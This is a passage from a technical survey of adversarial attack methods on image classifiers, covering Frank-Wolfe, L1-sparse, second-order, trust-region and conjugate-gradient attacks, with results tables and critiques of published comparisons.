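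On MNIST, where γ was 0.5, the distortions were much closer. Later results also suggest that the method does not always produce small changes. When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20 steps of Frank-Wolfe on CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, the largest pixel changes were close to the limit, whether or not the networks had adversarial training.

Even a real reduction in distortion would matter little in a fixed-budget test. If ε is 0.05, successful perturbations of size 0.019 and 0.049 lower robust accuracy by the same amount. Smaller perturbations matter if the evaluator wants to know the least change that fools the model, or the attacker wants to avoid notice. In those cases, the right comparison is between Frank-Wolfe and either minimum-norm attacks such as DDN or PGD run at several values of ε, but Chen and colleagues tested neither.

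### Frank-Wolfe with estimated gradients

Chen and colleagues also built a black-box version, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of points on either side of the current image. They compared it with two other attacks that estimate gradients from queries. NES-PGD feeds its estimates into PGD, and the bandit attack improves its estimates by reusing information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. Each attack could make up to 50,000 queries per image.

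| Attack | MNIST success | Average queries | ImageNet success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES-PGD | 96.8% | 5,349 | 88.0% | 26,303 |
| Bandit attack | 86.1% | 8,689 | 72.0% | 27,173 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 99.9% | 1,144 | 98.4% | 15,099 |

Here the success rates do differ. Frank-Wolfe broke 246 of the 250 ImageNet images and NES-PGD broke 220, while using over 70% more queries. The bandit attack was quicker on the easiest images but fell behind on the hard ones. (The Frank-Wolfe figures are for random directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Directions drawn from a sphere did about as well.)

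It is less clear that the Frank-Wolfe step caused the improvement. Gradient estimates from a few queries are noisy, and averaging them reduces the noise. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues set Frank-Wolfe's momentum to 0.999, so its direction depends on a long history of estimates. They also shrank the step's weight γ over time. They tuned four of Frank-Wolfe's settings but only the learning rate of NES-PGD, leaving NES-PGD's other settings at recommended values. Running PGD on the same averaged estimates, with a shrinking step size, would have separated the effect of the Frank-Wolfe step from that of less noisy gradients.

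The convergence theorem for this version doesn't help either, because it requires T × d random directions at every step, where d is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, that is more than 268,000 directions per step even if T is 1, but the experiments used 25.

### Sparse attacks under an L1 limit

Frank-Wolfe seems better suited to an L1 limit. PGD needs a more complicated projection there, while a Frank-Wolfe step only requires finding the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) uses Frank-Wolfe for its L1 attack for this reason.

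They also had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, which changes the LMO's solution. Suppose that ε is 1, three pixels have values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and their slopes are 5, −3 and 2. The formula for the plain L1 ball would raise the first pixel by 1, to 1.4, which is out of range. The correct routine sorts the pixels by the steepness of their slopes and pushes each in turn to the end of its range until the total change reaches ε. It raises the first pixel by 0.6, to 1, then lowers the second by the remaining 0.4, to 0.1, and leaves the third unchanged. Kang and colleagues averaged the LMO's solutions with equal weights. They didn't compare the attack with PGD.

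The argument that a Frank-Wolfe step takes less computation than projection weakened two years later, when Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed how to project exactly onto the same set, the part of the L1 ball that contains valid images, in O(d log d) operations. Sorting the pixels for the LMO takes about as long, and both calculations take little time compared with a pass through a large network.

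#### Away steps and pairwise steps

Frank-Wolfe has a known weakness on sets with corners, such as the L1 ball. It can only move towards a corner, so a pixel that seemed useful early on keeps part of the budget long after other pixels have become better choices. Each step multiplies that pixel's share by 1 − γ, so the share never reaches zero unless γ is 1. When the best point lies between several corners, the method zigzags among them and slows down.

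Two variants address this by keeping a list of the corners used so far and the weight of each. An away step moves directly away from the worst corner on the list, which shrinks its weight and scales up all the others. A pairwise step takes weight from the worst corner and gives it to the best one, leaving the rest alone. Suppose that ε is 1 and the attack has raised three pixels by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first pixel is now the worst choice and the third is the best. With a step size of 0.2, the three methods give:

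| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary Frank-Wolfe | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Away step | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Pairwise step | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The ordinary step takes budget from the second pixel too, even though that pixel didn't need correcting. According to Braun and colleagues, Wolfe proposed away steps in 1970, and decades later researchers proved that they make the method converge much faster on certain convex problems. A neural network's loss doesn't satisfy the conditions of those proofs, so whether the variants help an attack has to be tested.

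Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, published a test of the variants in December 2025. On CIFAR-10 they attacked ResNet-56, a small convolutional network, with L1 limits of up to 64/255. These are the results at that largest limit after ten steps, for a model with 94.37% accuracy before the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Average number of values changed |
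|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19% | 2,957 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 92.08% | 2.8 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 92.13% | 2.0 |
| Frank-Wolfe with away steps | 92.10% | 2.8 |

Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy by 2.29 points, while PGD lowered it by 0.18. Neither momentum nor away steps improved on the basic method. Fewer than three values changed on average, so away steps probably had few bad corners to remove. Korotkova and Katrutsa describe the pairwise variant and show a successful example, but give no accuracy figures for it.

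Even the largest of these limits, 64/255 or about 0.25, is only enough to change one colour value of one pixel by a quarter of its range. Croce and Hein used a limit of 12 for CIFAR-10, about 48 times as large. PGD was also a weak baseline here, because it spread the budget over nearly all of the image's 3,072 values and changed each by an average of about a fiftieth of one brightness level. A good L1 attack concentrates its budget on a few pixels, as the steepest-step argument shows. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for sparse steps than for Frank-Wolfe, since PGD can also take sparse steps.

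The results for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, probably contain a copying error. Its accuracy was 97.28% before the attack, 97.21% after five steps of Frank-Wolfe at the largest limit, and 97.22% after ten steps with momentum, but the table lists 92.08% for ten steps of basic Frank-Wolfe. All four accuracies in that row, one for each limit, are identical to those for ResNet-56, as is the average number of changed values. Without that row, there is no reliable evidence of a large effect on the transformer.

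The gap in running time between the two methods varies too much across models to support a claim about speed. On ResNet-56, ten steps of PGD took about 100 times as long as ten steps of Frank-Wolfe. On the transformer, five steps took 2.09 seconds with PGD and 1.94 with Frank-Wolfe. Since both methods need one gradient per step, the large gap on ResNet-56, the smaller network, probably comes mostly from the implementation.

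#### A stronger L1 version of PGD

Croce and Hein improved PGD itself for L1 limits. Earlier versions projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped the pixels to valid values, which can leave much of the allowed change unused. Suppose the limit on the total change, ε, is 0.5, two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5, and a step would raise them by 0.6 and 0.4. Projecting onto the ball reduces the changes to 0.35 and 0.15. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.15, a total of 0.25. Croce and Hein's exact projection applies both limits together and gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which total the full 0.5.

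Their attack, L1-APGD, also adapts how many values it changes at each step. From the original image, Kang and colleagues' LMO returns the steepest step that respects both limits. For ε = 12, that step would typically change a little over 24 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, which Croce and Hein considered too few for fast progress. L1-APGD therefore begins by changing a fifth of the values at each step, then changes fewer as the best perturbation found so far becomes sparser. To get a better starting point, it spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε and the next 30% in one of radius 2ε before searching within the real limit of ε.

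With 100 iterations and the cross-entropy loss, L1-APGD reduced accuracy more than SLIDE, an earlier L1 version of PGD, on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 12. The difference on those 11 ranged from 1.4 to 11.7 points. One network trained for L2 robustness, for example, had 27.1% accuracy under L1-APGD and 32.3% under SLIDE. The exception was a model known to mask its gradients, on which a gradient-free attack did best.

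Croce and Hein also used L1-APGD for adversarial training. A network trained with ten steps of the attack kept 60.3% accuracy under an L1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier model. They did not compare L1-APGD with a Frank-Wolfe attack, and Korotkova and Katrutsa did not include L1-APGD in their comparison. A useful test would run L1-APGD and Kang and colleagues' version of Frank-Wolfe on the same robust models at ε = 12, with the same loss and number of gradient evaluations.

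### Frank-Wolfe in adversarial training

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of training images, so its cost grows with the number of attack steps. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used Frank-Wolfe to decide how many steps are worth taking. Their method relies on a measure they call the distortion ratio, the L2 length of an L-infinity perturbation divided by the greatest length it could have:

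distortion ratio = ‖δ‖₂ / (ε√d)

The ratio is 1 when every pixel is at its limit. Because a Frank-Wolfe perturbation is a weighted average of sign vectors, the ratio falls whenever signs change along the way. Consider a two-step attack that starts with a weight of 1 and then uses γ. A pixel whose slope keeps its sign ends at its limit, while one whose slope changes sign ends at a distance of ε|1 − 2γ| from its original value. If a fraction q of the pixels change sign, then

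distortion ratio = √(1 − 4qγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.95 if 10% of the signs change and 0.84 if 30% do.

A ratio near 1 means that the second gradient had mostly the same signs as the first, so a one-step attack would have produced nearly the same perturbation. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove this for any number of steps by bounding the distance between the early and final perturbations. The relationship doesn't hold for PGD, because large enough steps can push every pixel to its limit however often the gradient's signs change.

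A drop in the ratio is also a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks still resists them but suddenly loses its robustness to attacks with more steps. In the experiments, the ratio fell sharply when this happened. A two-step Frank-Wolfe attack was enough to detect the failure, even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images.

Their training method adjusts the number of steps once per epoch, which is one pass through the training data:

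1. Attack the first few batches with two steps of Frank-Wolfe and average the distortion ratio.
2. If the average is above a chosen threshold, halve the number of steps used in the previous epoch, down to a minimum of one.
3. Otherwise, add two steps, up to a fixed maximum.
4. Use this number for the rest of the epoch.

They compared it with PGD training and with cheaper one-step methods over 30 epochs at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack:

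| Training attack | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Minutes | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.38% | 49.8 | 23.10% | 49.8 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 44.12% | 15.3 | 21.99% | 15.3 |
| One sign step from a random start | 35.97% | 11.1 | 16.47% | 11.0 |
| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe, low threshold | 41.80% | 11.5 | 19.97% | 11.9 |
| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe, high threshold | 45.09% | 16.9 | 21.64% | 15.1 |

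On CIFAR-10, the high threshold came within 0.3 points of ten-step PGD in about a third of the time. Compared with two-step PGD, the adaptive method was about one point better on CIFAR-10 but took 1.6 minutes longer to train. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.35 points worse and took almost the same time.

When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts replaced PGD with Frank-Wolfe and kept the number of steps fixed, robustness and training time were about the same. The savings over ten-step PGD therefore come from taking fewer steps, and Frank-Wolfe provides a way to tell when fewer are enough that takes little computation. Their measurements also suggest why the two attacks perform so similarly on robust networks. Across three architectures, 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on adversarially trained networks had distortion ratios close to 1, so the signs of the gradient hardly changed along the path. Frank-Wolfe then ends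 up near a corner of the L-infinity ball, and PGD should end up near the same corner because it follows much the same signs.

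## Does curvature information help?

PGD and Frank-Wolfe attacks use only the slope of the loss. A second-order attack also uses the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the slope changes as the input changes. Second-order attacks on classifiers have not clearly beaten PGD with the same loss and amount of computation, although using curvature saves many steps in some other optimization problems.

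### The quadratic model of the loss

Near an input x, the second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss by a quadratic:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The term gᵀδ is the linear estimate Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ that PGD uses. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope at pixel i changes as the value of pixel j changes.

Newton's method jumps to the point where the quadratic approximation to the loss is flat, δ = −H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. This point is a maximum only if the loss curves downwards in every direction. For a single pixel with slope 2 and curvature 10, the Newton step is −0.2, which is the minimum of the quadratic. An attacker should instead increase the pixel's value as far as the perturbation limit allows.

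A second-order attack therefore has to maximize the quadratic over the allowed set. For an L2 ball of radius ε, a solution on the edge of the ball satisfies

(λI − H)δ = g

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a non-negative number no smaller than the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the strongest upward curvature. In a small ball, λ is large and δ is almost parallel to the gradient. In a larger ball, δ tilts towards directions in which the loss curves upwards. Suppose that g = (4, 1.2), only the second pixel has curvature, equal to 30, and ε = 0.1. Following the gradient gives δ = (0.096, 0.029) and a predicted gain of 0.430. The best point is (0.08, 0.06), with a gain of 0.446. Curvature doubles the change to the second pixel but adds only 4% to the predicted gain.

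Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) point out in *SOAR* that the problem is NP-hard under an L-infinity limit, so no known method solves every case quickly. If the loss curves upwards, a best point lies at a corner of the ball, but there are too many corners to check.

Storing H is also a problem. It has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and more than 22 billion for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Attacks instead compute its product with a vector v from two gradients:

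Hv ≈ (∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)) / h

The gradient at x is already known, so approximating each Hessian-vector product takes one extra gradient. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) say in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that computing the product exactly takes about as long. PGD could use each extra gradient to take another step.

### L-BFGS and the first attacks

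L-BFGS avoids these products by estimating curvature from gradients it has already computed. If the last step moved the input by s and changed the gradient by y, the approximate Hessian B that L-BFGS uses must satisfy Bs = y. For example, if increasing one pixel by 0.1 raised the gradient entry for that pixel from 2 to 3, the curvature along that move is about 10. The method stores only the last few pairs of s and y and computes an approximate Newton step from them.

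Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a version that keeps every pixel in its valid range. As Carlini and Wagner restate it, the attack minimizes

c‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where t is the target label. If c is too large, the perturbation is too small to produce the target label. If c is too small, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore searches over c for the smallest successful perturbation, and each value of c requires a new optimization. Upward curvature is no obstacle here, because a targeted attack lowers its loss. The penalty also adds 2c to the curvature in every direction, which helps to give the Newton step a definite answer. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software library of attacks, also include SLSQP, a solver that accepts the target condition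 as a constraint and needs no search over c.

Gradient methods displaced L-BFGS mainly because they needed less computation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for one gradient to be enough. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the right direction changes the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score changes by about 0.96, even though each input changes only slightly.

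The fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.25, fooled a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, on 89.4% of MNIST test images. Training on such attacks reduced that figure to 17.9%. L-BFGS had required too much computation to run inside a training loop. These results showed that a single step was fast and often sufficient, but not that it found more errors than L-BFGS.

### How much curvature a classifier has

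Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These units divide the space of images into regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. The margin loss is the difference between two logits, so its Hessian is zero within each region, and an attack on this loss has no local curvature to use.

The cross-entropy does have curvature, because of the softmax. Singla and colleagues give the exact formula within a region:

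H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, and J is the Jacobian, whose rows are the gradients of the logits. The label does not appear, so targeted and untargeted attacks face the same Hessian. If moving along v changes logit i at a rate uᵢ, the curvature along v is

vᵀHv = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ)²

This is the variance of the rates uᵢ under the probabilities pᵢ, which is never negative. H is therefore positive semidefinite, so the loss never curves downwards within a region, and a plain Newton step moves towards lower loss. The loss also curves in at most one fewer direction than there are classes. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is at most nine directions out of 3,072, so H has no inverse and the Newton formula needs modifying before an attack can use it.

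#### Two classes

Suppose that the logit of the true class exceeds the other by a·x plus a constant, with a = (3, −1), and that the true class has probability p = 0.9. Then

g = −(1 − p)a = (−0.3, 0.1)

H = p(1 − p)aaᵀ, with rows (0.81, −0.27) and (−0.27, 0.09)

Multiplying these gives Hg = (−0.27, 0.09) = 0.9g. The gradient and the curvature lie along the same line, so the Hessian adds no new direction. A Newton step restricted to that line is (0.33, −0.11), which raises the true class's probability to about 0.96. Reversing the step gives the gradient direction again.

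Ma and colleagues derive the same alignment for logistic regression. The loss depends on the image only through a·x, so the best perturbation lowers a·x as far as the limit allows, whatever the curvature. The fast gradient sign method is therefore optimal for this model under an L-infinity limit. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, raising the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

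#### More classes

With three classes, curvature can change the direction. Suppose that raising pixel 1 raises only the second class's logit, by the same amount, and that pixel 2 does the same for the third class's logit. The first class is correct, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The gradient g is (0.3, 0.1), and its product with the Hessian, Hg, is (0.06, 0). Moving along the gradient makes pixel 1's slope steeper and leaves pixel 2's slope almost unchanged, so the quadratic's best point in an L2 ball is further towards pixel 1 and the more probable wrong class.

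The margin loss makes this correction without second derivatives, since its gradient is (1, 0). Liu and colleagues' SDM attack also favours the strongest wrong class. Changing the loss may therefore provide part of what a second-order attack gains on the cross-entropy.

The correction also shrinks when the network is confident. Singla and colleagues proved that if the predicted class has a probability near 1 and many other classes share the rest evenly, nearly all the curvature in H lies along one direction, almost parallel to the gradient. Using a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, they also compared the perturbation that maximizes the linear estimate with the one that maximizes the quadratic estimate, each with a penalty on size. The two were similar when the network was confident and could differ considerably when it was not. Curvature may therefore matter most late in an attack, near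 the decision boundary.

#### Smooth activations and region boundaries

If a network uses smooth units instead of ReLU, its logits curve too. This adds the term Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)∇²zᵢ to the cross-entropy's Hessian, where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The term can have either sign, so the cross-entropy can curve downwards. The margin loss is also no longer piecewise linear. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of the activation function and found that robustness was consistently best when its maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, so networks with curved logits are realistic targets.

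ReLU networks also bend at the boundaries between regions, where the slope jumps. The Hessian at a single point does not include these jumps, but a finite difference can. Suppose a loss has slope 1 up to a distance of 0.01 and slope 3 beyond it. A finite difference over 0.001 gives a curvature of zero, and one over 0.05 gives (3 − 1)/0.05 = 40. The step size h therefore determines whether an attack's curvature estimate includes the jumps.

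### How close the quadratic comes to the worst case

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, bounded the error from replacing the loss with its quadratic. Let L_A be the highest real loss in the ball, and L_Q the real loss at the point that maximizes the quadratic. If the loss has three continuous derivatives, then

|L_A − L_Q| ≤ 2ε‖g‖_q + 2ε²‖H‖_{p,q} + ε³M/3

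The limit uses the Lp norm, and ‖g‖_q is the size of the gradient in the matching Lq norm, which is L1 for an L-infinity limit and L2 for an L2 limit. ‖H‖_{p,q} is the largest Lq norm of Hv over all v with Lp norm 1. M bounds the third derivatives, which measure how quickly the curvature changes.

This bound is too loose to favour second-order attacks. Its first term alone is twice the entire gain that the linear estimate predicts. With g = (3, −0.5) and ε = 0.1 under an L-infinity limit, the predicted gain is 0.35 and the first term is 0.70. The proof never uses the fact that the chosen point maximizes the quadratic, so the bound would hold for any allowed perturbation. Using that fact removes the first two terms:

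1. The quadratic is at least as high at its own maximizer as at the true worst point.
2. At either point, the quadratic differs from the real loss by at most ε³M/6.
3. The real loss at the worst point can therefore exceed the real loss at the quadratic's maximizer by at most ε³M/3.

Halving ε divides the error bound for the second-order estimate by eight. The same argument for the linear estimate gives a bound proportional to ε², so halving ε divides that bound by four. A second-order step is therefore more accurate in a small enough ball, but PGD can also improve its accuracy by taking several short steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

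The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly, and it assumes the attack has found the quadratic's exact maximum. Even on a smooth loss, M can be large. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.999, a logit lead of 6.9, and the attacker can reduce the lead by 8. The quadratic predicts a loss of 0.04, but the real loss is 1.38, and the model now misclassifies the image. Ma and colleagues point out that when a model is confident, both its gradient and its Hessian at the original image are close to zero and give little information about the loss further away.

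Ma and colleagues built a defence, SOAR, which trains a network to keep a bound on the quadratic's worst case low. They reduced the problem by measuring the derivatives after one PGD step. The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 56.06% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 53.40% under untargeted APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 18.25% under AutoAttack's targeted APGD with the DLR loss. Changing the loss and targeting specific classes exposed most of the weakness without a second-order attack.

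### Second-order attacks in experiments

#### A randomized attack

In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) reasoned that adversarial training can flatten the loss around an image until the gradient nearly vanishes. The second-order term ½δᵀHδ then dominates, and the best direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. To approximate it, they start from a random direction d and compute Hd by a finite difference. Because they assume the gradient at x is zero, the difference reduces to the gradient at a randomly shifted point. They average such gradients over Gaussian noise, then take a normalized PGD step along the average.

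The averaging undermines the second-order explanation. For small shifts, the gradient at x + d is about g + Hd. The noise d has mean zero, so averaging cancels Hd and leaves g, plus effects of third order and higher. The method is gradient ascent on a smoothed copy of the loss, which can help when the original loss is flat or jagged.

Li and colleagues tested it on MNIST networks with an L2 limit of 4. "Madry" is standard PGD training. TRADES is a variant that also keeps the outputs on clean and attacked images close, and ensemble training uses attacks made on other networks.

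| Training method | Norm used in training | Accuracy under L2 PGD | Accuracy under randomized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | L-infinity | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | L-infinity | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| Ensemble | L-infinity | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Madry | L2 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| TRADES | L2 | 91.7% | 81.7% |

On two networks trained for a different norm, the attack found adversarial examples for nearly every image on which PGD had failed. It improved on PGD much less when the norms matched, and not at all against ensemble training. Li and colleagues did not see a similar result on CIFAR-10.

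The paper does not report PGD's step size or number of steps, so readers cannot tell whether it was well tuned. Averaging also requires several gradients per step. AutoAttack did not appear until the following year. The experiments did not include a gradient-free attack, which could have helped show whether the two networks were simply masking their gradients.

#### A trust-region attack

A trust-region method limits each step to a radius within which its model of the loss has recently been accurate. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to the difference between the predicted class's logit and that of another class. After each step, the attack divides the actual change in this difference by the predicted change. It typically enlarges the radius if the ratio is above 0.9 and shrinks it if below 0.5.

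The attack omits the Hessian for ReLU networks because it is zero, so the paper's main results come from adaptive step sizes. On undefended ImageNet networks, the attack needed perturbations about as small as those of Carlini and Wagner's attack and ran up to 37.5 times faster. Every attack reduced accuracy to below 0.1%, so the comparison measures speed and perturbation size, not whether one attack finds adversarial examples that another misses.

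They tested the Hessian separately on two undefended CIFAR-10 networks with Swish, a smooth activation. Both versions of the attack used a fixed radius of 1. The results for an AlexNet, whose accuracy was 76.6% before the attack, were:

| Steps | First-order accuracy | Second-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.51% | 50.96% |
| 2 | 28.17% | 26.97% |
| 3 | 12.45% | 10.73% |
| 5 | 2.61% | 1.79% |
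| 10 | 0.46% | 0.44% |

Using the Hessian lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points, and by almost nothing after ten steps. Both attacks took the same number of steps, but each second-order step also needs Hessian-vector products, so it takes at least twice as much computation as a first-order step. A fairer comparison would let the first-order attack take twice as many steps of half the length. Yao and colleagues say the second-order version takes significantly more computation, but they do not report such a test.

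#### A Hessian-free attack

*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) approximates H⁻¹g by combining g, Hg, H²g and so on, without forming H, then steps in that direction and projects. The Newton step has the opposite sign, −H⁻¹g, and would lower the cross-entropy of a ReLU network. Reversing the sign makes the attack raise the loss, but it does not lead to the quadratic's maximum in an L2 ball, because multiplying by H⁻¹ favours directions with little curvature, while the maximum favours directions with a lot. In the three-class example, H⁻¹g is (1.67, 1.67), which gives both wrong classes equal weight, although the quadratic favours the stronger one.

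The published results nevertheless look strong. These are accuracies at ε = 8/255:

| Dataset and network | Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Hessian-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD | 43.66% | 42.62% | 39.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | PGD | 55.37% | 48.66% | 40.31% |

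PGD used much less computation and a single step size, 2/255. At the precision that Qian and colleagues recommend, their attack needs between 65 and 117 Hessian-vector products per step on CIFAR-10, so four steps would take at least 260 gradients, compared with PGD's 20. AutoAttack used more computation than either and still left the PGD-trained networks with higher accuracies. On the SOAR network, however, it found errors that the Hessian-free attack missed on almost 16% of images.

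The baseline figures are another reason to doubt the comparison. The ResNet-18 with PGD training has exactly the same clean, fast-gradient-sign and PGD accuracies that Ma and colleagues had published for a smaller ResNet-10. The SOAR network's MNIST accuracies on clean images and under three attacks match Ma and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10. Qian and colleagues probably copied at least some baselines from the earlier paper, in which case the attacks in one row were not all run on the same network. Unless the attacks are rerun on the same models, the apparent gains over AutoAttack are not reliable evidence.

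#### Frank-Wolfe steps on the quadratic

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared a second-order attack with ten steps of PGD under L2 limits. Their attack maximized the quadratic with three Frank-Wolfe steps, using only four gradients in total. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was slightly more successful than PGD against robust networks but much less successful against undefended ones, whose losses are less regular.

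This may be an advantage of Frank-Wolfe rather than of curvature. The attack estimates the quadratic's gradient at a perturbation v as

g + (∇L(x + hv) − g) / h

If h is 1, this is exactly ∇L(x + v), the gradient of the real loss, so the quadratic drops out and the method is an ordinary Frank-Wolfe attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts chose values of h between 0.95 and 1.25 when they used the same calculation to train CIFAR-10 networks. If the attack used similar values, it was close to Frank-Wolfe on the real loss.

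The calculation did save work in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained with three of these steps kept 50.5% accuracy under ten-step L-infinity PGD on the cross-entropy, compared with 51.5% for a network trained with ten PGD steps.

### Curvature for choosing a step size

Measuring curvature along a single line takes much less computation than computing a full Hessian. If the slope along the current direction is 3 at the start and 1 after a move of 0.02, the curvature is about −100, and a quadratic fit peaks 0.03 from the start. An attack can use this estimate to avoid stepping past the peak, even if it chooses its direction from the gradient alone. Conjugate-gradient attacks use the change between successive gradients to choose a new direction.

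*SORA* (2026) uses a quadratic model to choose step sizes in fast adversarial training. Networks trained with one fixed step can become robust to that step while remaining vulnerable to shorter ones. The method adapts the step to the local curvature with almost no extra computation, whereas computing the Hessian explicitly is impractical for large problems.

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) uses a different kind of curvature, that of the decision boundary. The attacker sees only the predicted label, estimates the boundary's curvature at every iteration, and uses the estimate to guide an existing search called CGBA. This could help even on a ReLU network, where the margin loss has no curvature within a linear region, because the boundary can still bend where regions meet.

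## Why do conjugate-gradient attacks find errors that tuned gradient ascent misses?

A conjugate-gradient method mixes the current gradient with the direction of the previous step. It sets the proportions by comparing successive gradients, so it never needs a Hessian. In 2022 Keiichiro Yamamura and co-authors used this method in the Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) attack, which found adversarial examples for slightly more images than APGD did on almost every robust model they tested. The advantage probably comes from ACG making longer moves and trying more wrong classes along the way, rather than from conjugacy itself. APGD gains at least as much when it targets those classes one at a time.

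### Conjugate directions on an elongated hill

For example, the loss −½(a² + 9b²) is a hill with its peak at (0, 0) that curves nine times as strongly along b as along a. Its gradient at (a, b) is (−a, −9b). Gradient ascent that starts at (9, 1) and always moves to the highest point along the gradient direction goes to (7.2, −0.8), then (5.76, 0.64). Each step crosses the ridge and covers only a fifth of the remaining distance to the peak, so about 11% of the original distance is left after ten steps.

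The conjugate-gradient method takes the same first step, along (−9, −9). At (7.2, −0.8) the gradient is (−7.2, 7.2), and the method adds 0.64 times the previous direction to it:

(−7.2, 7.2) + 0.64 × (−9, −9) = (−12.96, 1.44)

On a quadratic hill with two variables, the second conjugate-gradient direction points straight at the peak, so the second step reaches it. This direction, v, is conjugate to the first direction, u, meaning that uᵀHv = 0, where H is the Hessian. Moving along v therefore leaves the slope along u unchanged, so the second step does not undo the first. On a quadratic hill with d variables, the method reaches the peak in at most d steps.

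The weight of 0.64 comes from the Hestenes-Stiefel formula, which needs only gradients:

βₖ = gₖ·(gₖ − gₖ₋₁) / sₖ₋₁·(gₖ₋₁ − gₖ)

Here g is the gradient and s the direction of the step. In the example, the top is 103.68 and the bottom is 162.

### From conjugate gradients to ACG

Under an L-infinity limit, each ACG iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient gₖ at the current point, and then βₖ.
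2. Form the new direction, sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁. The first step uses the gradient alone.
3. Take a sign step along it and project: δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + η · sign(sₖ)).
4. Update the step size η by APGD's rule. Whenever that rule returns the attack to its best point, also restore the direction that led there.

Very little of the theory applies to an attack. The guarantee holds for a quadratic with a single peak and an exact search along each line, whereas an attack has a loss with many peaks, preset step sizes and a projection. The sign step alone removes most of what made the method work on the hill. The conjugate direction (−12.96, 1.44) and the plain gradient (−7.2, 7.2) have the same signs, so ACG and PGD would make the same move there. Their moves differ only at pixels where the old direction's contribution is larger than the gradient and has the opposite sign.

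The formula for β can also break down in a ReLU network. The margin loss has a constant gradient within each linear region, so if two successive points fall in the same region, the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero. Otherwise, β depends on how the gradient jumps between regions.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for β with an extra minus sign, which would turn 0.64 into −0.64 and make the second direction miss the peak. The extra sign is probably a misprint, but if the attack's code also has it, the attack's directions are not conjugate even on a quadratic.

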